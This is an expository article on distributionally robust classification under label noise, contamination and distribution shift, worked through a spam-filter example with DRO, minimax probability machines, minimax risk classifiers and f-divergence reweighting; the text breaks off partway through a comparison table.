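# Distributionally robust classifiers trained on noisy or adversarial data

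## Classifiers, untrusted data and worst-case training

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Developers usually obtain one by machine learning. They gather examples that someone has already categorized, and a computer searches for the rule that fits those examples best. This works well if the examples are right and later inputs resemble them, but often neither is true. People record wrong categories, software corrupts inputs, some contributors lie, and the world changes after data collection ends. One response is to train a distributionally robust classifier. Developers specify a set of probability distributions that might describe the data, then look for the classifier whose worst performance across the set is best.

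A spam filter will serve as the example. Its input $x$ is an email, represented as a list of numbers: how often each of several thousand words occurs, how many links the message has, and whether the sender is in the address book. The label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The labels come from users, who either press a "report spam" button or leave it alone. Some press it by mistake, and others press it to get rid of a newsletter they once ordered. A few of the accounts belong to spammers, who label their own messages as legitimate. Next year's spam will also differ from this year's, however accurate the labels are.

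### Loss, risk and the quantity that training minimises

Let $f$ be a filter and $f(x)$ its verdict on a message. The 0-1 loss $\ell(f;x,y)$ is 1 if $f(x)\neq y$ and 0 if the verdict is right. The risk of $f$ under a distribution $P$ of labelled messages is its expected loss,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f;x,y)],$$

which for the 0-1 loss is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows $P$. A developer can compute the average loss over $n$ examples, the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from some class of candidate filters, the one for which this average is lowest.

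If a filter is fixed in advance, its average error on a sample estimates its true error rate well. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, implies that with 1,000 independently drawn messages, the probability that the observed error rate differs from the true one by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. But training picks the filter after looking at the messages, so a guarantee for ERM must cover all the candidate filters at once, which takes more data.

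When labels are unreliable, the average no longer estimates the error rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls it a disagreement rate, because it measures how often the filter disagrees with the recorded labels, not how often it is wrong. If users mislabel one message in ten at random, a perfect filter has a disagreement rate of 10%.

The 0-1 loss is also awkward to minimise. It is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so a small change in the filter usually changes nothing and gives the search no direction. Diochnos discusses a simple class of rules, those that require every feature on a chosen list to be present, for which ERM on noisy examples is computationally hard. Developers therefore minimise a smoother surrogate loss. Take a linear filter, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score $w\cdot x$ and reports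 spam if the score is positive. The product $y\,(w\cdot x)$, the margin, is positive when the verdict is right and large when it is right by a wide distance. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use the two most familiar surrogates as their examples for classification:

$$\text{hinge: } \max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x), \qquad \text{logistic: } \log\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\right).$$

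Both losses are convex in $w$, so a computer can reach the minimum by going steadily downhill. Their drawback is that a single wrong label can add a lot to the total. A message with margin $-10$ has a 0-1 loss of 1, a logistic loss of about 10 and a hinge loss of 11. If the filter is right about this message and the user's label is wrong, that one bad label adds as much to the total hinge loss as eleven messages lying exactly on the filter's boundary.

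### How training data go wrong

The clean distribution, $P_0$, is the distribution the training data would have had without corruption. The training distribution, $P_{\text{train}}$, is the one the examples come from. Researchers have proposed many models of how they differ, and the guarantees depend heavily on which model one assumes.

Random label noise is the mildest kind. Each message is drawn from $P_0$, and its label is then flipped with probability $\eta$, whatever the message contains. The rate $\eta$ must be below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information. Real mistakes are seldom this uniform. In class-conditional noise, the rate depends on the true label, so users might report 1% of their legitimate mail as spam and fail to report 20% of their spam. Both models treat all messages of a class alike, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled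 Corruptions* (2026) points out, but newsletters surely attract more false reports than letters from friends do. Instance-dependent noise lets the rate vary with the message. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) writes $\rho_+(x)$ for the probability that a spam message $x$ is labeled "legitimate" and $\rho_-(x)$ for the probability of the reverse mistake, and requires $\rho_+(x)+\rho_-(x)<1$ for every $x$. Without that condition, the recorded label could be uninformative about the true label, or negatively correlated with it, for some kinds of mail.

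Label noise leaves the messages themselves intact. Contamination does not. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the examples come from a mixture,

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,P_0+\varepsilon H,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small fraction and $H$ can be any distribution whatever. Each draw is clean with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise comes from $H$, which may produce invented messages with invented labels. Random label noise is a special case: set $\varepsilon=\eta$ and let $H$ be the clean distribution with every label reversed. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, note a limit on Huber's contaminator, who can add bad data to the distribution but cannot subtract good data from it. A wider model lifts this limit. It admits every training distribution within total variation distance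 $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, which means that the two may differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to any event.

Strong contamination, as Li and colleagues define it, gives the adversary still more power. First, $n$ clean examples are drawn from $P_0$. The adversary then inspects all of them and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon<1/2$ with arbitrary points. With 10,000 messages and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the adversary can replace 200. He could replace every genuine bank alert, provided there are no more than 200, with a phishing message marked "legitimate". Huber's model would also produce about 200 bad messages, but they would replace genuine ones at random, so most of the bank alerts would remain.

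Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the examples open to tampering are selected. Under noise they are selected at random, though an adversary may then decide what to do with them. A poisoner chooses which examples to target, within a budget. By this definition strong contamination counts as poisoning, although statisticians use it as a general worst case, with no particular attacker in mind.

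All these models leave most examples unchanged. But every example can also be slightly off, because software rounds the numbers or cuts long messages short. Blanchet and colleagues model this case with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into another. If we measure how far a message moves by the change in its word counts, a bound on the Wasserstein distance between $P_0$ and $P_{\text{train}}$ allows a small change to every message. Since the bound applies to the average, it also allows a large change to a few messages and none to the rest.

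### From the clean distribution to the test distribution

Corruption is only one of the things that can separate a filter's record in training from its later performance. Blanchet and colleagues and Li and colleagues both lay out the whole route, which in the notation used here is

$$P_0 \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{contamination}\ }\; P_{\text{train}} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{sampling}\ }\; \hat P_n \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{shift}\ }\; P_{\text{test}}.$$

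Here $\hat P_n$ is the empirical distribution, which gives weight $1/n$ to each of the $n$ training examples, and $P_{\text{test}}$ is the test distribution, on which we evaluate the trained filter.

The error at the contamination link is the gap between $P_0$ and $P_{\text{train}}$, which more data will not close. Ten million messages with a tenth of the labels reversed give a very precise estimate of the corrupted distribution, but they don't improve the estimate of the clean one.

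Sampling introduces statistical error. A finite sample has accidental patterns, such as a rare surname that occurs in three spam messages and no others, and a flexible filter will learn them. This overfitting shrinks as $n$ grows.

The shift at the end of the chain is the difference between the clean distribution and the test distribution. It can come from new kinds of spam, new customers, or a company changing the format of its invoices. Although the last arrow starts from the sample, both papers measure the shift from $P_0$. Next year's mail is a changed version of this year's real mail, and there is no reason to expect it to contain this year's labelling errors.

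The order of the links can change. Under strong contamination, a clean sample is drawn first and then tampered with, so the first two links swap places. The order matters less than when the developer chooses a filter, and Blanchet and colleagues sort errors by whether they occur before or after that choice. Contamination happens before it and leaves traces somewhere in the data, while shift happens afterwards, so the data may hold no trace of it. They class overfitting with shift because the damage appears only when the filter is used on new mail.

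### The worst case as an opponent

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for the errors that come after the decision. The developer replaces the single distribution in the definition of risk with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, a set of distributions that the filter might have to face, and solves

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f;x,y)].$$

One can read the formula as a two-move game. The learner picks a filter $f$, then an opponent who sees $f$ picks the distribution $Q$ in $\mathcal{U}$ on which $f$ has the highest expected loss. That loss is the worst-case risk of $f$. The learner anticipates this response, so it chooses the filter with the lowest worst-case risk.

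A hypothetical example shows how DRO and ERM can choose different classifiers. Suppose that 90% of the training messages are letters and 10% are newsletters. Filter A errs on 2% of the letters and 30% of the newsletters, while filter B errs on 5% of the letters and 10% of the newsletters. On the training mixture, A has an error rate of 4.8% and B has one of 5.5%, so ERM chooses A. If the opponent can raise the share of newsletters to as much as 40%, the worst-case risk is 13.2% for A and 7% for B, so DRO chooses B. This choice adds 0.7 percentage points of error if the mixture never changes. DRO chooses B only if the developer sets the limit on the newsletter share above roughly 13%. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the empirical distribution, the opponent cannot change the mixture, and DRO is the same as ERM.

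Planning for the worst case is much older than machine learning. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimising the maximum risk in a 1939 paper, according to the University of St Andrews website, and Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, made such minimax solutions part of a general theory of decisions. His approach was meant for a statistician who has no prior probabilities for the possible states of the world and therefore picks the procedure with the smallest risk in the worst state. The rule is often criticised as too pessimistic. Leonard Savage found it unduly conservative in 1951 and suggested minimising the maximum regret instead, as *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) recounts. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) objects that the rule treats Nature as a malevolent opponent who reacts to one's choice, regardless of any evidence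 about which states are plausible.

DRO keeps Wald's rule but answers the complaint by limiting which distributions the opponent can choose. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between two older approaches, stochastic programming, which assumes a single known distribution, and robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst single outcome regardless of its probability. They credit the first such model to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

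Scarf's opponent could choose any distribution that matched the known averages. An opponent who reweights can't change the training messages but can count some more heavily than others, as with the newsletters above. An opponent who moves examples can rewrite the messages, up to a limit on the average amount of change. For the last two kinds, a single number, the radius, usually sets how far the set of allowed distributions extends from its centre, which is most often the empirical distribution. The worst-case risk bounds the risk on future mail if the test distribution lies inside this set, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it does.

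### Recovering the clean distribution is a different task

The word "robust" has an older meaning in statistics that is easy to confuse with this one. Kuhn and colleagues trace the phrase "distributional robustness" to Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers. Robust statistics is about recovering what the clean distribution would have shown when part of the sample has already been corrupted, deliberately or by accident. In the simplest case, estimating an average, a single extreme value can move the sample mean arbitrarily far but barely changes the median.

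Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by the order of play. In robust statistics the adversary has moved already. The spoiled sample is on the table, most of it is still good, and the statistician can try to undo the damage. They express this as

$$\min_{f}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f;x,y)],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of distributions that the clean data might have had, given the sample. The maximum has become a minimum. A developer who follows this rule looks for the cleaned-up version of the data that some filter fits best, for instance by leaving out the few messages that fit worst. DRO gives exactly such messages more weight when its opponent works by reweighting.

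The formula recovers some classical robust estimators, but it is an interpretation of them and not how they were originally derived. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Xie in which squared errors, with weights chosen in the estimator's favour from a suitable set, lead to the sample median. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) makes the same division, treating methods that trim outliers during training as min-min problems and DRO as a min-max problem.

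The spam filter needs protection against both wrong labels in its training data and changes in future mail. The ambiguity set in the standard DRO formula is centred on the developer's sample, so if that sample is contaminated, the set has the wrong centre. Li and colleagues therefore use two separate limits. The fraction $\varepsilon$ limits how many training examples an adversary may have replaced, and a radius limits how far the test distribution may lie from the clean one. They also propose a test for any method meant to handle both problems. The method should reduce to ordinary learning with outliers when the radius is zero, and to ordinary DRO when $\varepsilon$ is zero. They argue that many existing formulations fail at least one of these conditions.

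## Minimax classifiers built from a few known averages

Developers can design a spam filter using the same approach as Scarf's newsvendor model. They estimate a few averages from the training messages, such as the mean number of links in spam, and consider every distribution whose averages match those estimates, either exactly or within a margin. Kuhn and colleagues call this set of distributions a moment ambiguity set.

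Some textbook inequalities give the worst case over a set of this kind. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity lies $k$ or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $1/k^2$, whatever its distribution. For $k\geq 1$ some distribution reaches that limit exactly, so $1/k^2$ is the highest probability an opponent can achieve when the mean and variance are fixed.

### The minimax probability machine

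Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, built a classifier on the one-sided version of this inequality. They assume only that the developer knows the mean vector and covariance matrix of each class. An earlier conference paper, *Minimax Probability Machine* by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, contains the derivation.

The filter reports spam when $w\cdot x\geq b$. Write $\bar x_+$ and $\Sigma_+$ for the mean and covariance of spam, and $\bar x_-$ and $\Sigma_-$ for those of legitimate mail. The score of a legitimate message has mean $w\cdot\bar x_-$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_- w}$. If the threshold lies $d$ standard deviations above that mean, the highest possible probability of a false alarm is

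$$\sup\,\Pr(w\cdot x\geq b)=\frac{1}{1+d^2}.$$

The same formula holds for missed spam, with the distance measured downwards from the spam mean. Moving the threshold lowers one of these error rates and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when the threshold is equally far from both means, in standard deviations. Call that distance $\kappa$. The best direction $w$ is the one that makes it largest:

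$$\kappa=\max_w\frac{w\cdot(\bar x_+-\bar x_-)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w}+\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}},\qquad \text{worst-case error}=\frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}.$$

Finding $w$ is a convex problem that takes about as much computation as training a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that minimises the hinge loss. Because the bound holds in each class separately, it also holds for any mixture of spam and legitimate mail.

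Suppose that legitimate messages contain 3 links on average and spam contains 11, with a standard deviation of 2 in both classes. The best threshold is 7 links, two standard deviations from each mean, so $\kappa=2$ and the worst-case error is 20%. This error arises from an unusual distribution in which a fifth of the legitimate messages have exactly 7 links and are misclassified, while the rest have exactly 2. If link counts followed a normal distribution, the same threshold would misclassify only about 2.3% of the mail. Lanckriet and colleagues show that, in general, assuming normal distributions changes the guaranteed error rate but not the boundary.

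Their experiments show how pessimistic the guarantee can be. On five benchmark datasets, test accuracy averaged over 50 random splits always exceeded the guaranteed accuracy. With a linear boundary, the guarantee for the breast cancer data was 84.4%, and the classifier scored 97.2%. For the Pima diabetes data, the guarantee was 31.2%, worse than random guessing, but the classifier scored 73.8%. Nonlinear boundaries helped on some datasets. On the sonar data, they raised the guarantee from 62.4% to 87.1% and the accuracy from 75.1% to 89.8%.

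Very different distributions can share the same mean and covariance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a moment set therefore always includes some implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Preparing for them can make the classifier worse. *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines* (2026) replaces the worst case with a normal distribution in several later variants of the minimax probability machine. The versions that assume a normal distribution performed best in 71% of cases, and for three of the variants they beat their worst-case counterparts 90% of the time.

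Another weakness of the bound, which matters more for corrupted data, is that it treats the means and covariances as known. In practice, developers estimate them from the training sample, as *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (2012) notes. Lanckriet and colleagues left the consequences open in the conference paper, but dealt with estimation errors in the 2002 article by making a simple change to the input data. In *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017) put limits on the estimation errors into the minimax problem, which regularises each class in proportion to the uncertainty about its moments.

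### Minimax risk classifiers

Minimax risk classifiers have used intervals for the averages since they were introduced in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020). *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) developed the theory further.

The developer first chooses a feature mapping $\Phi(x,y)$, a list of numbers computed from a message and its label together. One entry might be 1 if the message is spam and has more than five links, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of all messages that are spam with more than five links. Usually each property of a message gets one entry per class, which equals the property for messages of that class and zero for the rest. The training sample gives an average $\tau_j$ for each entry, and the ambiguity set is

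$$\mathcal{U}=\{Q:\ |\mathbb{E}_Q[\Phi_j(x,y)]-\tau_j|\leq\lambda_j\ \text{ for every } j\}.$$

The margins $\lambda_j$ allow for sampling error. For $D$ properties that never exceed $C$ in absolute value, and $K$ classes, Mazuelas and colleagues show that

$$\lambda_j=C\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2DK/\delta)}{n}}$$

is wide enough for all the true averages to lie in their intervals at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 200 properties bounded by 1, two classes and 10,000 messages, the margin for 95% confidence is 0.044.

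The classifier may randomise. Let $h(y|x)$ be the probability with which it gives label $y$ to message $x$. Its expected 0-1 loss on a labelled message is $1-h(y|x)$, which is linear in $h$ and has no jumps, so there is no need for a surrogate loss. Nor does the developer restrict the search to linear filters or any other family. The problem is to find, among all possible rules, the one that solves

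$$\min_h\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[1-h(y|x)].$$

The inner maximum runs over infinitely many distributions, but one can replace it with a search over a single coefficient per feature. Take any vector of coefficients $\mu$, and let $c$ be the largest value of $\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-h(y|x)$ over all messages and labels. Then $1-h(y|x)\leq 1-\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)+c$ for every labelled message. Averaging both sides over a distribution $Q$ in the set, whose feature averages lie within $\lambda$ of $\tau$, gives

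$$\mathbb{E}_Q[1-h(y|x)]\ \leq\ 1-\tau\cdot\mu+c+\lambda\cdot|\mu|,$$

where $|\mu|$ holds the absolute values of the coefficients. Every $\mu$ thus gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. Under mild conditions the best $\mu$ gives the worst-case error exactly, which is the duality theorem that the method rests on.

It remains to choose $h$. For a given $c$, the probability $h(y|x)$ must be at least $\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-c$ for each label, and the probabilities for one message can't add up to more than 1. The smallest $c$ that leaves room for such a rule is

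$$\varphi(\mu)=\max_{x,\,\mathcal{C}}\ \frac{\sum_{y\in\mathcal{C}}\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-1}{|\mathcal{C}|},$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ runs over the non-empty sets of labels. Training therefore amounts to solving

$$\min_\mu\ 1-\tau\cdot\mu+\varphi(\mu)+\lambda\cdot|\mu|.$$

This is convex and can be written as a linear programme. Checking every possible message is infeasible, so in practice the maximum in $\varphi$ runs over the training messages. Mazuelas and colleagues bound the resulting error and show that it goes to zero as the number of training messages grows.

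The last term penalises large coefficients, most heavily for features whose averages are least certain. Many coefficients end up at exactly zero. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (2023) points out that a subset of the features is therefore enough to reach the optimal worst-case error.

Given the solution $\mu^*$, the classifier assigns each label a probability proportional to $\mu^*\cdot\Phi(x,y)-\varphi(\mu^*)$, with negative values set to zero. If all the values are zero, it picks a label uniformly at random. A deterministic version always picks the label with the highest $\mu^*\cdot\Phi(x,y)$. Its error rate is at most twice that of the randomised rule. Whenever it errs, another label scored at least as high as the correct one, so the randomised rule gave the correct label a probability of at most one half.

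The minimum reached in training is an upper bound on the classifier's error. A second linear programme gives a lower bound by finding the lowest error the classifier could have under any distribution in $\mathcal{U}$. Both bounds hold if the true averages lie in their intervals, and neither requires held-out test data. For a classifier trained in some other way, the developer can find an upper bound by holding its probabilities $h(y|x)$ fixed and minimising $1-\tau\cdot\mu+c+\lambda\cdot|\mu|$ over $\mu$ alone. The programme for the lower bound works for any fixed classifier.

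### When the best answer is a coin toss

The width of the intervals affects the classifier as well as the bound. Suppose the only feature is an indicator for the spam class, so its average is the share of spam. The share estimated from the training data is 0.7, with a margin of 0.1, so the true share may be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Labeling every message as spam has a worst-case error of 0.4, and no other rule does better.

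If the margin is 0.25, the interval for the share of spam runs from 0.45 to 0.95, and calling everything spam now has a worst-case error of 0.55. The minimax rule is a coin toss, which is wrong half the time whatever the share. Any rule that favours spam does worse than that when the share is 0.45, and any rule that favours legitimate mail does worse when the share is 0.95.

The training problem gives the same answers. It has one coefficient $\mu$, and for $\mu$ between 0 and 1 it minimises $0.5+(\lambda-0.2)\,\mu$. For $\lambda=0.1$ the minimum is 0.4, at $\mu=1$, and larger values of $\mu$ raise the expression. For $\lambda=0.25$ the penalty outweighs the evidence, so the minimum is 0.5, at $\mu=0$. The minimiser switches from $\mu=1$ to $\mu=0$ at a margin of $\lambda=0.2$, where the interval first reaches one half.

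A tight error bound does not show that a classifier is good. The coin toss has tight bounds because its error is exactly 0.5 under every distribution. But if the share of spam really is 0.7, calling everything spam is wrong only 30% of the time, so the data contained useful information that the coin toss did not use.

### Accuracy and bounds on benchmark data

Mazuelas and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on six public datasets, using simple threshold features like the one for links. They estimated errors by tenfold cross-validation and computed the bounds by training once on all the data.

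| Dataset | Lower bound | Error | Upper bound | Error of SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic | .16 | .18 | .21 | .18 |
| Haberman | .24 | .27 | .27 | .26 |
| Indian liver | .28 | .29 | .30 | .29 |
| Diabetes | .22 | .26 | .28 | .24 |
| Credit | .12 | .15 | .17 | .16 |
| Glass | .22 | .36 | .47 | .34 |

Among eight classifiers, the minimax risk classifier had an average rank of 2.7. The SVM ranked 2.0 and a related adversarial method 2.5, while random forests ranked 5.3 and decision trees 7.0. The minimax risk classifier's error lay between the bounds on every dataset, and the bounds were far apart only for Glass. Some of the tight cases are less impressive because one class makes up most of the data (74% in Haberman and 71% in liver), so always predicting that class would have done about as well.

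The margins in this experiment were $0.25/\sqrt{n}$. For features between 0 and 1, the paper's theorem would require margins more than eight times as wide for 95% confidence. The bounds in the table are therefore good estimates of the error, but they are not guaranteed to hold with 95% confidence. The 2022 experiments also used narrow margins by default. Mazuelas and colleagues explain that a margin wide enough to cover the sampling error with high probability for any distribution is usually much wider than the actual error in a given sample, and that training with it can make the classifier needlessly conservative.

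Across the ten datasets in the 2022 comparison, the bound differed from the error by around 0.05 for the randomised rule and around 0.1 for the deterministic one. The deterministic rule was usually more accurate. Its error was within one percentage point of a cross-validated SVM's on all ten, whereas the randomised rule was seven points worse on one. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer the deterministic rule despite its looser bound.

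### Widening the intervals for corrupted data

*Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) states that the upper bound applies when the set contains the distribution that generated the training samples. If the data is contaminated, that is the contaminated distribution, but the developer wants a bound for the clean distribution.

Suppose no feature exceeds $B$ in absolute value and an adversary replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ examples. Each of the $\varepsilon n$ replacements changes a feature's sum over the sample by at most $2B$, so the feature's average moves by at most $2\varepsilon B$. If the clean average was within $\lambda_j$ of the clean sample's average, it is within $\lambda_j+2\varepsilon B$ of the corrupted sample's average. Widening every interval by $2\varepsilon B$ therefore restores the bound with the same confidence as before. This holds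 even if the adversary inspects the whole sample first, because the argument doesn't depend on which examples he replaces. Under Huber's model, or a total variation limit of $\varepsilon$, the training distribution's average also lies within $2\varepsilon B$ of the clean distribution's average.

Unlike the sampling margin, this allowance for contamination doesn't shrink with more data. With 10,000 messages, features bounded by 1 and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the sampling margin is about 0.044 and the contamination margin is 0.04. With a million messages, the sampling margin falls to 0.0044 and the contamination margin is still 0.04.

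Widening the intervals worsens the bound by at most $2\varepsilon B$ times the sum of the absolute values of the old coefficients $\mu^*$, because keeping those coefficients in the new training problem adds that amount and the new optimum is no worse. The wider intervals also raise the penalty on every coefficient, so the coefficients of features that carry little information drop to zero first.

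In the one-feature example, the indicator is always 0 or 1, so replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample moves its average by at most $\varepsilon$. (Subtracting one half from the feature makes $B=1/2$, and the general formula then agrees.) If 5% of the labels may be forged, the margin grows from 0.1 to 0.15 and the worst-case error from 0.4 to 0.45. At 10%, the interval reaches one half, and the training data no longer give any reason to prefer one class. Better statistical methods can't prevent this, because an adversary who controls 5% of the sample can make clean shares of 0.65 and 0.75 both look like 0.7.

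With many features, separate widening is also more cautious than necessary. A forged message can count as spam with an attachment or as legitimate mail with an attachment, but not both, so an adversary who controls 2% of the data can't raise both shares by two percentage points. The widened set still includes distributions in which both are two points higher.

Developers can avoid part of this drawback by training with narrow intervals and widening them only to compute the bound. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that if the errors in the averages exceed the training margins, the classifier's error can exceed the upper bound by at most the excess on each feature times the absolute value of its coefficient, summed over the features. They use this result to attach high-confidence bounds to classifiers trained with small margins, and it works equally well for contamination. In the one-feature example,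 training with a margin of 0.1 produces the rule that calls everything spam, and correcting its bound for a margin of 0.25 gives 0.55. That guarantee is worse than the coin toss's, but if the share of spam is 0.7, the rule's actual error is 0.3.

The intervals can also allow for a change between the clean distribution and the test distribution. If next year's averages may differ from this year's clean ones by up to $s$, each interval needs a further margin of $s$. The classifier then depends only on the total margin, so it does not use the fact that contamination, unlike a future shift, leaves most of the sample good.

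None of this works for unbounded features, because replacing a single message can shift an estimated average by more than any finite margin. The minimax probability machine has this weakness whenever its features are raw counts. For example, the filter that separates messages at 7 links might have learned its figures for legitimate mail from 1,000 messages. If someone replaces one message that has 3 links with another that has 10,003, the estimated mean of legitimate mail rises from 3 to 13, above the spam mean of 11, and its standard deviation rises from 2 to about 316. The recomputed threshold is about 11 links, but the classes have switched sides, so messages with few links now count as spam. The machine's worst-case error is above 99.99%, so the developer can at least see that something has happened.

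Mazuelas and colleagues' experiments use bounded features: thresholds, sines and cosines. A developer who wants to keep the link count as a feature can cap it at 50. Contamination of 2% then moves the average by at most one link, but the filter treats a message with 60 links the same as one with 600. The 2022 paper also mentions replacing the sample average with an estimator designed for heavy tails. This keeps the sampling margin small when genuine messages occasionally have enormous counts, but the developer still needs a separate allowance for messages an adversary replaces.

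## Worst cases made by reweighting the training examples

An opponent who reweights is constrained by the $n$ training messages themselves, not just by a few of their averages. Let message $i$ count $r_i$ times as much as it does under ERM, so that its probability changes from $1/n$ to $r_i/n$. The multipliers $r_i$ must be nonnegative and average 1, and an f-divergence limits how far they can move from 1.

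### From many weights to one threshold

The "f" in the name stands for a convex function that is zero at 1. Since $f$ already denotes the filter, the function is $\phi$ here, as it is in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues. The divergence is the average of $\phi(r_i)$ over the sample, and the ambiguity set contains every reweighting with

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(r_i)\leq\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the radius. Taking $\phi(r)=\tfrac12(r-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, and $\phi(r)=r\log r-r+1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. CVaR fits the same scheme if $\phi(r)$ is zero up to $r=1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond it. No message may then count more than $1/\alpha$ times as much as before, and the opponent does best by spreading all the weight over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the sample.

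With 10,000 messages the opponent has 10,000 weights to choose, but a duality argument reduces the problem to one or two numbers. Define the conjugate $\phi^*(s)$ as the largest value of $rs-\phi(r)$ over all $r\geq0$. Then $rs\leq\phi(r)+\phi^*(s)$ for every $r$ and $s$. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on message $i$, pick any threshold $\eta$ and any $\lambda>0$, and set $s=(\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda$. Multiplying by $\lambda$ and averaging over the sample gives

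$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i\ \leq\ \eta+\lambda\rho+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\phi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\right),$$

because the multipliers average 1 and their divergence is at most $\rho$. The right-hand side no longer contains the weights, so it bounds the loss under every distribution in the set. Its minimum over $\eta$ and $\lambda$ equals the worst-case risk, a result that Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit to Ben-Tal and colleagues and to Shapiro. If the loss is convex in the filter's parameters, the right-hand side is convex in those parameters, $\eta$ and $\lambda$ together. A developer can then minimise over all of them at once and has no game left to solve.

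For the chi-square set one can eliminate $\lambda$ as well. Only messages with losses above $\eta$ can raise the average of $r_i(\ell_i-\eta)$, and the radius caps the average of $r_i^2$ at $1+2\rho$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the bound below, and the best $\eta$ makes it exact:

$$\min_\eta\ \eta+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For CVaR the cap $r_i\leq1/\alpha$ leads in the same way to

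$$\min_\eta\ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+.$$

Duchi and Namkoong place both formulas in one family, in which the excess over the threshold is raised to different powers. A loss below the threshold adds nothing, so filters that do well by these criteria have small tails of high losses. For the KL set, the best $\eta$ has a closed form, which leaves only minimizing $\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big)$ over $\lambda$.

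The minimisers also reveal the opponent's weights:

| Set | Weight on a message with loss $\ell$ |
|---|---|
| CVaR | $1/(\alpha n)$ above the threshold, zero below it |
| Chi-square | proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+$ |
| KL | proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so never zero |

For CVaR, messages exactly at the threshold share whatever weight remains.

### Ten messages, one of them mislabelled

Suppose a filter has a logistic loss of 0.1 on each of seven ordinary training messages and 0.8 on each of two bank alerts, a rare group. It classifies a tenth message correctly, but a user mislabeled it, so the recorded loss is 3.0. The mean loss over the ten messages is 0.53.

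CVaR at 20% is the average loss on the worst two messages, $(3.0+0.8)/2=1.9$. The threshold formula with $\eta=0.8$ gives the same value, $0.8+5\times0.22=1.9$. The mislabelled message carries half the weight, the two bank alerts share the other half, and the seven ordinary messages carry none. In gradient descent, each message affects the filter's update in proportion to its weight times the slope of its loss. The mislabelled message has a steeper loss than the bank alerts, so it affects the update more than both of them together.

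If the tenth message were labeled correctly, its loss would be about 0.05, and CVaR at 20% would be 0.8, with all the weight on the bank alerts. On clean data, the opponent can therefore put weight on a neglected group that nobody has marked, which is the method's main attraction. But it selects examples only by their high losses, and wrong labels also produce high losses.

A chi-square opponent with radius 0.02 moves much less weight. Write $m$ for the mean of the losses and $s$ for their standard deviation, here 0.868. Because the multipliers average 1, the opponent's gain over the mean is the average of $(r_i-1)(\ell_i-m)$. By Cauchy-Schwarz this is at most $\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$, and he reaches that limit by choosing

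$$r_i=1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-m}{s}.$$

The worst-case mean is therefore $m+\sqrt{2\rho}\,s=0.53+0.2\times0.868$, or about 0.70. The table compares the weights, with a KL opponent of the same radius added.

| | Loss | ERM | Chi-square, 0.02 | KL, 0.02 | CVaR, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary message | 0.1 | 10% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
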